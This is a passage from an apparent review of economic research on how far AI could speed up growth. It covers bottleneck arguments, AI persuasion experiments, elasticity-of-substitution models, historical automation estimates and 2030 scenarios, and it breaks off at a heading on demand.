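A long test also delays growth more than it limits it. If research teams started three times as many seven-year projects each year as before, and the same share succeeded, they would finish three times as many each year from the seventh year onwards. Only a shortage of something else, such as laboratories, materials or volunteers, would limit the eventual number of new products.

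AI has done best in fields such as mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, where data are abundant and answers are quick to check. Mukunda infers from this that the problems left over will be those where intelligence is worth less. This is plausible if the problems and tests stay fixed, but researchers can also use intelligence to invent faster tests for problems with slow feedback, as the Wrights did.

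### Finite resources

According to Fukuyama, China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and almost everything else if they grew at 10 per cent a year. How soon depends on how much of each resource is needed to produce a dollar of output. If that amount falls by 3 per cent a year while output grows by 10 per cent, resource use grows by 6.7 per cent a year and doubles in about 11 years. To keep resource use constant, the amount per dollar would have to fall by 9 per cent a year at 10 per cent growth, but only by 2 per cent a year at 2 per cent growth.

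A 9 per cent annual fall in resources per dollar would be hard to sustain for decades, so the premise is a good argument against 10 per cent growth for a century, but a weaker one against 15 years of it. In 15 years output would rise 4.2-fold, and if resources per dollar fell by 3 per cent a year, resource use would rise 2.6-fold. People with four times the income would not eat 2.6 times as much food, so the world would not need 2.6 times as much farmland, which it could not find. Energy is less restricted, because people use only a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

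Fukuyama regards global warming as the most obvious limit to growth already in sight. However, warming limits emissions rather than output, and research into cleaner energy can reduce emissions per unit of output. Unlike his other premises, this one would apply to any cause of fast growth, so it has little bearing on whether people overvalue intelligence.

### Water, medicine and housing

Fukuyama's political premise came from a talk by an engineer at a leading AI company, who predicted that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replied by listing people who might obstruct this. Residents do not want higher bills, water authority employees fear for their jobs, shopkeepers do not want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. He writes that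 a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

Field evidence supports Fukuyama in part. Phnom Penh's water utility needed political backing as well as engineering before it could collect its bills. Yet Fukuyama also writes that such cities lack an implementation plan, and much of the work of making one is cognitive. Someone has to work out what each group would lose, how the city could compensate it and which district should get new pipes first. AI could help a mayor with that work, but it could not give the mayor the authority to cut off a powerful customer who refuses to pay.

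Rich countries have similar problems. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, points out that builders have known how to make better housing for decades, but housing costs more than ever because building it depends on political will. Her main subject is medicine, where clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug. She cites Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the decades-long fall in the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research, which happened while scientific tools were becoming far more powerful. She also describes a baby whom doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. The scientists have everything they need to treat other children this way, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make it difficult.

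Eroom's law is strong evidence that better science was not enough by itself, but it does not show that better science cannot help. Teslo notes that the decline seems to have eased in the past decade, partly because genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work. Another cause was a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, for which regulators often ask for less evidence.

Predicting which drugs will work matters because companies also pay for the ones that fail. If trials cost $100 million per candidate drug and one in ten succeeds, each approved drug costs $1 billion. If AI picked candidates well enough for three in ten to succeed, that cost would fall to $333 million without any change in the rules, though each drug would still take seven years.

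The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) indicates how much of the economy has obstacles like these. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which combine heavy regulation with complex physical work, make up over a third of American GDP. Suppose these industries start with a third of all spending, their output never rises, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them and the rest of the economy is 0.5. Total output could then at most triple, however productive the other industries became. If that took 20 years, growth would average 5.6 per cent a year, more than twice the usual American rate but far from explosive.

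### Persuasive AI

Teslo describes a dinner at which someone from an AI company answered her point about political will by saying that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and already beat professional debaters in tests. If he is right, intelligence might overcome political obstacles.

Teslo argues that however intelligent AI becomes, a lack of intelligence is often not the main obstacle to change in the real world, and she cites the history of medicine as evidence. That history is useful evidence about better scientific tools, but no earlier tool could argue with voters or regulators. Experiments on persuasion are more directly relevant to her claim.

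*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. AI also raised nearly three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

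AI's advantage in persuasion is hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that the results should be visible by now because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use AI systems, but finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also concludes that the advantage probably does not carry over outside the lab, but warns that AI's persuasive abilities are much harder to measure than its skill at mathematics.

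One reason may be that people in an experiment have agreed to have the conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when they raised the subject. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The stealth effect may have been small because the chatbot had few chances to argue, rather than because its arguments were weak. But a real campaign faces the same problem, because voters can ignore it.

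Even a very persuasive AI would not necessarily get houses built. A homeowner who expects a new block of flats to lower the value of her house may understand the case for it and still oppose it. Opponents can use AI too. The Economist's Callum Williams, whom The Gradient quotes, imagines someone using GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection to a building project in five minutes, which a planning official then has to answer. AI could therefore slow political decisions down as well as speed them up. The experiments suggest that AI could change some people's views, but there is little evidence so far that it can remove the obstacles Teslo has in mind.

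### The pace of organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But like the critics, they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change.

Kapoor and colleagues object to treating a bottleneck as the end of the discussion. When someone predicts that superintelligence will cure nearly all diseases, a critic may reply that clinical trials take years, and the conversation usually stops there. The researchers want to go on to ask whether testing could be faster, what prevents companies from doing more of it by computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. Teslo works on this kind of reform and cites evidence that shorter trials greatly increase investment in treating a disease.

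Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. This is somewhat unfair, because Amodei lists five of them and calls physical laws absolute. The two sides really differ over timing, since Amodei expects AI itself to find ways round many human constraints within years, while Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to need deliberate reform.

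Both could be right about different industries. The speed at which old firms reorganise matters less where new ones can enter freely. A new software company can organise itself around AI from its first day and take customers from slower rivals, but a city has only one water authority and no easy way to replace it.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, turned the critique into an equation. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers all work that people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, though they take a great deal of thought. Total output is the CES function of the two sectors' outputs:

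Y = [ s·P^ρ + (1 − s)·I^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

P is physical output, I is intelligence output, and s is the physical sector's cost share when both equal 1.

Kording and Marinescu start with what they call effectors, the things that act on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful. A skilled driver moves more earth in an hour than a clumsy one, but once no movement is wasted, an even more skilled driver can't move any more with the same shovel. They call this intelligence saturation. In the formula, it occurs when σ is below 1 and P stays fixed.

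The next table assumes equal weights (s = 0.5) and holds physical output at 1.

| Intelligence | Output with σ = 0.5 | Output with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Without limit | 2 | No ceiling |

Doubling intelligence has a similar effect in both columns, so an economist watching the early years of AI could hardly tell which one applied. The effects of a hundredfold increase are very different. The Gradient gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings, where writing essays 100 times faster may only double the economy, which is almost exactly the result when σ is 0.5.

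Nobody has measured σ between these two sectors directly. Kording and Marinescu take a value of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. With equal weights, this value raises the ceiling from 2 to 2.8.

Proponents of this claim also cite indirect evidence. Computers and communications technology added no more than 1 percentage point a year to growth at their peak, despite enormous gains in computing. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time. In a study that followed children with IQs above 140 into adulthood, many had only moderate success. The researchers had also turned away two future Nobel Prize winners because their scores were too low.

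This evidence fits diminishing returns, but diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling on output. With σ at 2, a small increase in intelligence adds 0.5 units of output per unit of intelligence at first and 0.33 once there are ten units, but output can still rise without limit. Researchers would need to find that σ is below 1 to establish saturation. The chatbot results also come from the technology's first few years, when workers used it for a small part of their jobs.

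Even with σ below 1, the ceiling holds only while physical capacity is fixed. Kording and Marinescu keep it fixed in their main simulations because AI grows so much faster than anything else. In one simulation, AI capital doubles every six months, machines take over all intelligence work within five years, and wages rise quickly before levelling off. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that investment in physical capital would probably increase, and their formula implies a strong incentive for it. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold rise in intelligence makes an extra unit of physical capacity 3.3 times as productive, so factories, robots and power stations become better investments.

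The effect on growth depends on how fast that investment can expand capacity. Suppose intelligence rises tenfold in each of two decades, again with equal weights.

| σ | Growth of physical capacity | Output growth, first decade | Output growth, second decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 6.2% a year | 0.9% a year |
| 0.5 | 3% a year | 9.0% a year | 4.1% a year |
| 0.5 | 15% a year | 19.1% a year | 17.2% a year |
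| 2 | None | 15.8% a year | 21.5% a year |

Growth is fast in the first decade even when physical capacity is fixed, because intelligence is still far from saturation. In the second decade, with σ at 0.5, output grows only slightly faster than physical capacity. Fukuyama's conclusion is therefore close to correct if σ is well below 1 and AI does little to speed up building. According to figures that Kording and Marinescu quote, American capital input grew 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, and at that pace intelligence would soon saturate.

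Growth of 15 per cent a year in physical capacity would double the stock of factories, machines and power stations every five years. Amodei's vision of AI that directs people and runs robots describes how that might happen. The construction would also require land, materials and permits, which his critics think would be hardest for AI to supply.

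## Measuring how far unautomated tasks hold growth back, 2025–2026

If AI becomes very good at most tasks, growth depends on how much the remaining tasks hold output back. In 2025 and 2026, economists estimated this effect for research and for the economy as a whole.

### Slow steps in research

Amodei had asked how much being smarter helps with a given task. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned this into a calculation of how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress. (He is an economist at Northwestern University, and not the Charles Jones of the growth models.)

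In Jones's model, research consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. Machines, which include microscopes as well as AI, do some of these tasks and people do the rest. The speed of research depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). Jones expresses this elasticity as a bottleneck parameter, θ, equal to (σ − 1)/σ. He usually sets θ to −1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

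Suppose machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. The laboratory then spends its whole budget on the human tasks, which set the pace. If machines took a share s of spending beforehand, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so s is about a third. With σ at 0.5, research becomes 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments, which AI can't replace. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, research would become 1.44 times as fast.

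Research speeds up much more if machines also take over tasks from people. In the table, σ is still 0.5 and machines are still assumed to be infinitely productive at the tasks they do.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. By his formula, no amount of intelligence can achieve that until machines take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. In an example where machines start with half of all research tasks, they would need to become about 100 times as productive if they took over 60 per cent of the human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if they took over 80 per cent. If machines took over every human task without becoming more productive on average, research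 would be only 2.25 times as fast.

All these factors apply to progress per dollar of research spending. In the model, doubling the budget doubles progress, so total progress could rise further if firms spent more on research because discoveries had become cheaper. Firms would then compete for the people who do the remaining human tasks, and the model leaves out the resulting rise in pay.

The gains would also differ between fields, because pure mathematics is nearly all thinking, while experiments are a large part of the work in drug development and particle physics. Jones suggests measuring each field separately and cites PaperBench, a test that breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps. The best AI system at the time could do 21 per cent of the work. Such figures go out of date quickly, but anyone can repeat the test with a newer system.

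The value of σ is harder to estimate. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, using differences in who worked on each project, and got about 0.5 for the median field. Their estimate reflects how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one, which could be quite different from how far a brilliant AI system makes up for a shortage of experiments. Jones also notes that inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up by nearly that much.

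Faster research in some fields may still do little for the economy, because slow industries limit total output just as slow tasks limit a laboratory. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". The first burst of growth would also fade if ideas keep getting harder to find. He thinks a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible than a tenfold one and would still matter a great deal. If TFP grows by 2.6 per cent a year instead of 1.8, living standards after 150 years are about 50 times today's rather than 15.

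### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti derive a similar formula for the whole economy. Put the tasks that AI will do with unlimited productivity into one group, with cost share s and output X₁, and all other tasks into another. If σ is below 1, the exponent ρ in the CES function, (σ − 1)/σ, is negative, so the term s·X₁^ρ shrinks to zero as X₁ grows without limit. The other group's term stays at 1 − s, so total output goes from 1 to (1 − s)^(1/ρ). In terms of σ,

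output afterwards ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

A formula based on shares of spending is easier to use than one based on shares of tasks, because spending is recorded in national accounts but nobody has counted the economy's tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for half of labour's share of income, or a third of GDP.

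| σ | Gain from unlimited software (s = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | about 3,700% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Charles Jones also gives the 19 per cent figure in his essay on AI and the economic future, which Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites as a reason to expect modest growth for a decade or two. The figure is surprisingly low for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. It depends on σ and on the formula's assumption that everything else stays fixed, which means that the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards and nobody builds more machines.

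Suppose cognitive work, physical work and capital each earn a third of income and σ is 0.3. The gain in output from automating all cognitive work rises from 19 to 35 per cent once investment has restored the old ratio of capital to output. If the displaced workers also take up physical jobs, doubling the supply of that work, output ends up 2.7 times as high. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth. Retraining so many people would be slow, and some would never manage it, but 19 per cent still underestimates the gain over the next few decades if AI can do all cognitive work. Benjamin Jones's formula has a larger exponent for the same reason, because the laboratory in his model moves its money to the slow tasks.

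Weak links also mean that damage to one part of the economy does more harm. Charles Jones warns in the abstract of the published essay, reprinted by Taylor (2026) in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. His example is a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. In the CES formula with σ at 0.3, unlimited software raises output by 0.9 per cent, while losing nine-tenths of all software cuts output by half, at least until people find ways to do without it.

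### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure what automation has done for American growth since 1950. In their model, as in Zeira's, firms switch a task to machines as soon as a machine costs no more than a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. If machines improve by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people, then 20 years after the switch a machine does the task for about half of what a worker would cost.

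To apply this to history, they needed to know when machines took over which tasks. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but used ChatGPT instead. For each industry, it listed 100 to 150 tasks needed throughout the period, then estimated how far machines did each task in different years. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

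The rest is growth accounting with σ set at 0.3. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, which by itself raises the measured productivity of labour by 1.7/(1 − σ), or 2.4 per cent a year. The measured rise was 2.3 per cent. That leaves about −0.1 per cent a year for all other sources of productivity growth, including people getting better at the tasks they kept. These figures exclude the effect of more schooling, which the official statistics count separately. Yet TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year. Since capital received 35 per cent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti studied, the gap was at least 3.2 points.

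They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but no more tasks had been automated. The work machines already did would have become so abundant that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and the tasks still done by people would have held output back. Private business would have lost 87 per cent of its TFP growth. The loss was smaller in individual industries, from 20 per cent in computers to 57 per cent in motor vehicles, partly because most of those calculations stop automation in 1987 instead of 1950.

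| Assumptions for private business | Machines' lead over people, in points a year | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, with automation half as fast as ChatGPT estimated | 0.1 | Not reported |

A loss of more than 100 per cent means that TFP would have fallen. The choice of σ changes the size of the result, but an error in ChatGPT's estimates could eliminate it. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines improved hardly any faster than people, and in the software industry they improved more slowly than people. An error of that size is plausible, because ChatGPT had to judge how much of a task machines did in the 1950s from whatever sources it could find.

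Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft called its use of ChatGPT "the key 'weak link' in our results so far". In that draft, machine productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, and stopping automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of past growth to automation. It is fairly safe to conclude that automating new tasks has been important for growth, but the figure of 87 per cent is much less certain.

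### Two simulated futures

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ at 1 and φ at −2. Research receives a fixed share of output, and new ideas improve machines a lot and people only slightly. Automation raises output, higher output funds more research, and better machines take over more tasks. They simulate two versions. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business since 1950. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

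In the March 2026 draft, if past patterns continue, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is then 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 per cent. If all machines improve as computers did, growth reaches nearly 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Charles Jones presented newer figures in May 2026, in slides for a talk at Stanford, where the second version is called "Moore's Law everywhere".

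| Version | Past patterns: income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | Past patterns: income in 2060 | Machines improve as computers did: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 4% higher | 19% higher | Not given |
| March draft | 3% higher | 13% higher | 9.6% a year |
| May slides | 4% higher | 15% higher | 13.0% a year |

The results for past patterns hardly changed between the March draft and the May slides, but growth in the fast version rose by more than 3 percentage points. The fast version also starts from growth of 4.2 per cent a year in 2020 (4.7 in the slides), about twice the actual American rate, so the real economy was well behind it from the first year and would have to speed up sharply to catch up.

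The two futures differ in how strongly new ideas raise output and higher output, in turn, generates more ideas. In the March draft, if machines follow past patterns, 1 per cent more ideas eventually leads to enough research to add a further 0.95 per cent. Because this is just below 1 per cent, growth eventually levels off. With a population growing by 1 per cent a year, it approaches 19 per cent a year, but so slowly that nobody alive today would see that rate. If all machines improve as computers did, the further gain is 2.06 per cent and growth keeps accelerating.

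A value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to support a firm forecast for the distant future. The feedback was above 1 in the January draft, so revising the data changed the projected eventual outcome from infinite income to finite growth, but it had little effect on the projection for the next 50 years. Whether machines will ever do every task also matters mainly in the distant future. Jones and Tonetti tried three cases: machines never learn the last 3 per cent of tasks, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines end up doing every task. If past patterns continue, the three paths look the same for 75 years.

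In his slides, Charles Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a desert race for them in 2005.

### Estimating σ

Economists usually estimate σ by comparing places, industries or years in which wages differ relative to the cost of capital. If wages are 10 per cent higher in one region and factories there use 5 per cent more capital per worker, σ is about 0.5. The method can go wrong if, say, wages are higher because the workers are more skilled.

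Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that argues for an average elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and of 0.5 to 0.7. They choose 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks because firms respond to high wages partly by giving more tasks to machines, so the elasticity with automation held fixed must be lower than the one between capital and labour. Nordhaus, however, found a capital–labour elasticity close to 1, the value at which the ceiling on output disappears.

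Their other evidence is the income that firms earn from computers. Computing power has become far cheaper and more plentiful, so if σ were above 1, spending should have shifted towards it. The share of American business income going to information technology did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent, but it has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. This is good evidence that computing and other inputs have been complements, but it covers a narrow kind of capital. When Nordhaus also counted software and other intellectual property, he found that information capital was a growing share of all capital.

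Jones also sees weak links within single jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, since reading scans is only part of their work.

These values of σ may not hold for AI. They are estimated from wage differences that are small compared with the fall in the price of AI, and the CES function treats σ as constant however far prices move. The studies also don't compare cognitive with physical work, which is the relevant division if AI can do cognitive work long before robots can do physical work.

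Earlier machines also did one thing each, so a loom could not help when carers were scarce. An AI system that learns new jobs quickly could move to whichever task was holding output back, and firms would then find it much easier to replace labour than any past estimate implies. But AI may instead take the easy tasks first and leave those with no good substitute, which would make σ lower than in the past. Nobody yet has data that could settle this. At a cost share of one third, output would rise by 19 per cent if σ were 0.3 and more than triple if it were 0.75.

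### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey (2026) responds to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He accepts the historical part but thinks the forecast won't persuade anyone who expects AI to transform the economy, because little in the model is specific to AI.

One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task by the same percentage. In reality, automating the last human tasks becomes more profitable as they get more expensive, so inventors should concentrate on the tasks that hold growth back. This is a gap in the model. But high prices gave inventors the same incentive in the past, and nursing and building work remain hard to automate, so the historical pace of automation already includes any effect of that incentive. Coey's objection changes the forecast only if AI makes inventors better at responding to the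 incentive.

He also doubts that λ and φ will stay the same once AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and everything else stayed as in the March draft, the feedback based on past patterns would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually become explosive.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input beside capital and labour. This might change less than he hopes, since machines in the model can already replace people perfectly within a task, and a digital worker is in effect a machine that can do many tasks. His request for a separate account of self-improving AI is stronger, and Davidson and colleagues have since built such a model.

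Automation can also overcome weak links even when no one targets them. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at the tasks they already do, so capital's share of income keeps rising even when tasks are complements. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, it stays at about 36 per cent.

Some economists expect checking AI's work to be the last weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI carries out 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent, human oversight, would prevent runaway growth. By the cost-share formula, if oversight starts with 1 per cent of costs, output could still rise about sevenfold with σ at 0.3 and a hundredfold with σ at 0.5. Output could rise further if people who lost other jobs became checkers. On this argument, output could not become infinite, but it could grow very fast for a long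 period. Benjamin Jones notes that AI able to check its own work would reduce the need for human checkers.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor made the most direct challenge in July 2026, after hearing Charles Jones give a talk. He predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest simulation. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably keep doing for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, because robots now have software that can learn and mostly need better hardware. He argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

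That is correct for substitution between people and machines, but σ would still matter for energy, land and anything else in short supply, and the blogger expects energy to be among the next limits. He expects capable robots largely because AI has progressed rapidly on cognitive tasks, which is weak evidence about robots' hands and motors. His complaint about the data is fair, because the series that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023 and could hardly reflect the effect of recent AI.

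He also claims that Jones's model would produce his forecast if it used his assumptions. For a rough calculation, suppose robots can do everything from 2030, people invest 20 per cent of output, capital wears out at 5 per cent a year, and the capital stock starts at two and a half years' output. If machines improve by 10 per cent a year, about the pace in the computer industry, growth is 13 per cent in 2030 and about 26 per cent in 2040, before counting any speed-up in research. If machines improve by only 4 per cent a year, as they have in private business, growth in 2040 is about 11 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent by 2040 therefore requires robots that replace people within a few years and keep improving about as fast as computers have.

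## Scenarios for 2030 and the data so far, 2026

The published forecasts use such different models that it is hard to tell which assumptions explain their differences. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) runs low, middling and very high assumptions through a single model of the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, so it comes from an AI company, which benefits when people expect a lot from AI. But the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, and most of the model's parts are standard.

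### Three scenarios from one model

The model divides jobs into cognitive occupations, which employ 62 per cent of American workers, and all other occupations, such as building and cleaning, which AI doesn't directly affect before 2030. In cognitive occupations, AI either helps a worker with a task or does the task alone. Tasks are complements, with σ at 0.5. To a close approximation,

rise in TFP = labour's share of income × share of human work AI can affect × share of that work people do with AI × gain on that work

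The gain is a natural logarithm, so 0.45 means productivity on the task rises by 57 per cent. Under the middle assumptions, TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of human work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
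| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030, compared with no AI** | | | |
| GDP | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| TFP | 0.7% higher | 3.1% higher | 13% higher |
| Capital stock | 2.3% larger | 14% larger | 56% larger |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
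| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026. Judging by what people used Claude for, AI could affect 14 per cent of human work, and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of all human work. By 2030, the share of work people use AI for reaches 4 per cent in the modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial and 30 per cent in the extreme. The starting estimate is cautious because it counts tasks with little AI use as zero, but reaching 30 per cent from it would still take a 21-fold increase in three and a half years.

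GDP rises by more than TFP because firms need more machines, mostly computers, to automate work. In the substantial scenario, extra capital accounts for about 5 of the 8 percentage points. The capital stock without AI is worth 3.5 years' output, so a stock 56 per cent larger would require extra investment of about two years' GDP between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That is more than half of GDP each year, on top of ordinary investment of about a quarter of GDP. Korinek and colleagues do not model saving decisions, and they concede that their supply of capital is larger than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but they expect world markets to finance much of the computing. Financing is a weak point of the extreme scenario even if the technology arrives on time.

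The time displaced workers spend looking for new jobs also reduces output substantially. By the model's equations, if they could move to other occupations at once, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about 43 per cent higher, rather than 32 per cent. If they could move at once but the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, the gain would be 29 per cent.

Faster research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI. The gain is small partly because ideas keep getting harder to find, but mainly because research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so research effort rises only as much as GDP does. If research effort across the economy had doubled in mid-2026, the same equation would give about 5 per cent more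 ideas by 2030, and a tenfold increase would give 36 per cent more. Korinek and colleagues justify the small effect by arguing that physical tasks still limit research.

They also leave out several kinds of feedback. New ideas in the model do not improve AI or automate further tasks, machines get no better at the work they did before 2024, and robots do not improve rapidly. Any self-improvement by AI enters only through the assumed gain on each task. Korinek and colleagues therefore consider their research effect a likely lower bound. Korinek also helped build the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which such feedback can make growth explosive.

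Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median answers give roughly the substantial scenario when put into the model, but opinions differed widely. About 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 per cent expected it to cut the time at least in half. Thirty-nine per cent expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40 per cent said it never would.

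### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be more than twice the usual American rate. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things, all at once:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
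- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Fast growth may not require automating the whole economy. In the extreme scenario, growth passes 15 per cent with AI doing 30 per cent of human work and none of the physical tasks. Potlogea and Ho found something similar in simulations with the GATE model, though they doubt its near-term numbers.

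If the 32 per cent gain in the extreme scenario took 15 years instead of about four, it would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth. Moll and Imas's argument about the pace of automation is therefore stronger than their argument about how much of the economy it has to cover.

Rapid growth may not require explosive progress in research either. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself. The extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth with almost no contribution from new ideas. But it assumes that AI becomes much better at each task by 2030, and AI developers may need automated research to achieve that.

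Cyber incidents would have to be very damaging or very frequent to keep growth in single digits. If an economy would otherwise grow by 15 per cent and an attack destroyed 5 per cent of its output, it would still grow by about 9 per cent that year, and faster afterwards as firms recovered. Caution might be a greater danger to growth, because a bank or power company that fears such attacks could keep AI away from its most important systems for years, which would slow automation.

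Requiring five things at once makes double-digit growth sound less likely than it is. The five are linked, since AI good enough to automate most work quickly could probably also do much of the research and help defend computer networks. If each had a 60 per cent chance, the chance of all five would therefore be higher than the 8 per cent it would be if they were independent. The chance of double-digit growth would be higher still if one of the five turned out to be unnecessary.

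### Demand for what machines make

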